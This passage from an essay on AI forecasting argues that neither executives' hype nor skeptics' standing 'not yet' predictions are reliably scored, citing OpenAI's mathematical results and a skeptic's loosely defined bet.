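Some criticism of executives has also held up poorly. 24tv.ua's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу*, a report on Altman's claim that AI has surpassed the world's smartest scientists, recalls that people mocked OpenAI in 2025 for crediting GPT-5 with the intelligence of someone with a doctorate. A year later, OpenAI's models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The critics may have been right about GPT-5, but their mockery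 was a poor guide to the next year's progress. The article's newer complaint is that the explanations in OpenAI's math manuscripts are so tangled that scientists may need years to decipher them. This is a problem for mathematicians, but it doesn't show that the proofs are wrong.

Skeptics, like executives, can avoid having their predictions scored. Walsh offered to eat his hat, but he didn't specify which things count as trivial. An eight-year-old can tie her shoes and Astra can't, because it has no hands, so a win based on that task would prove little.

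The odds also favor anyone who says "not yet" every January. They will be right until AGI arrives, even if they know nothing about AI. Someone who always says that AGI is two years away will be wrong until it actually is about two years away. Neither record would help much in judging what they say next January. The forecasting institute's panelists are easier to learn from, because benchmark results come in long before 2050 and show which of them have underestimated the pace of progress.
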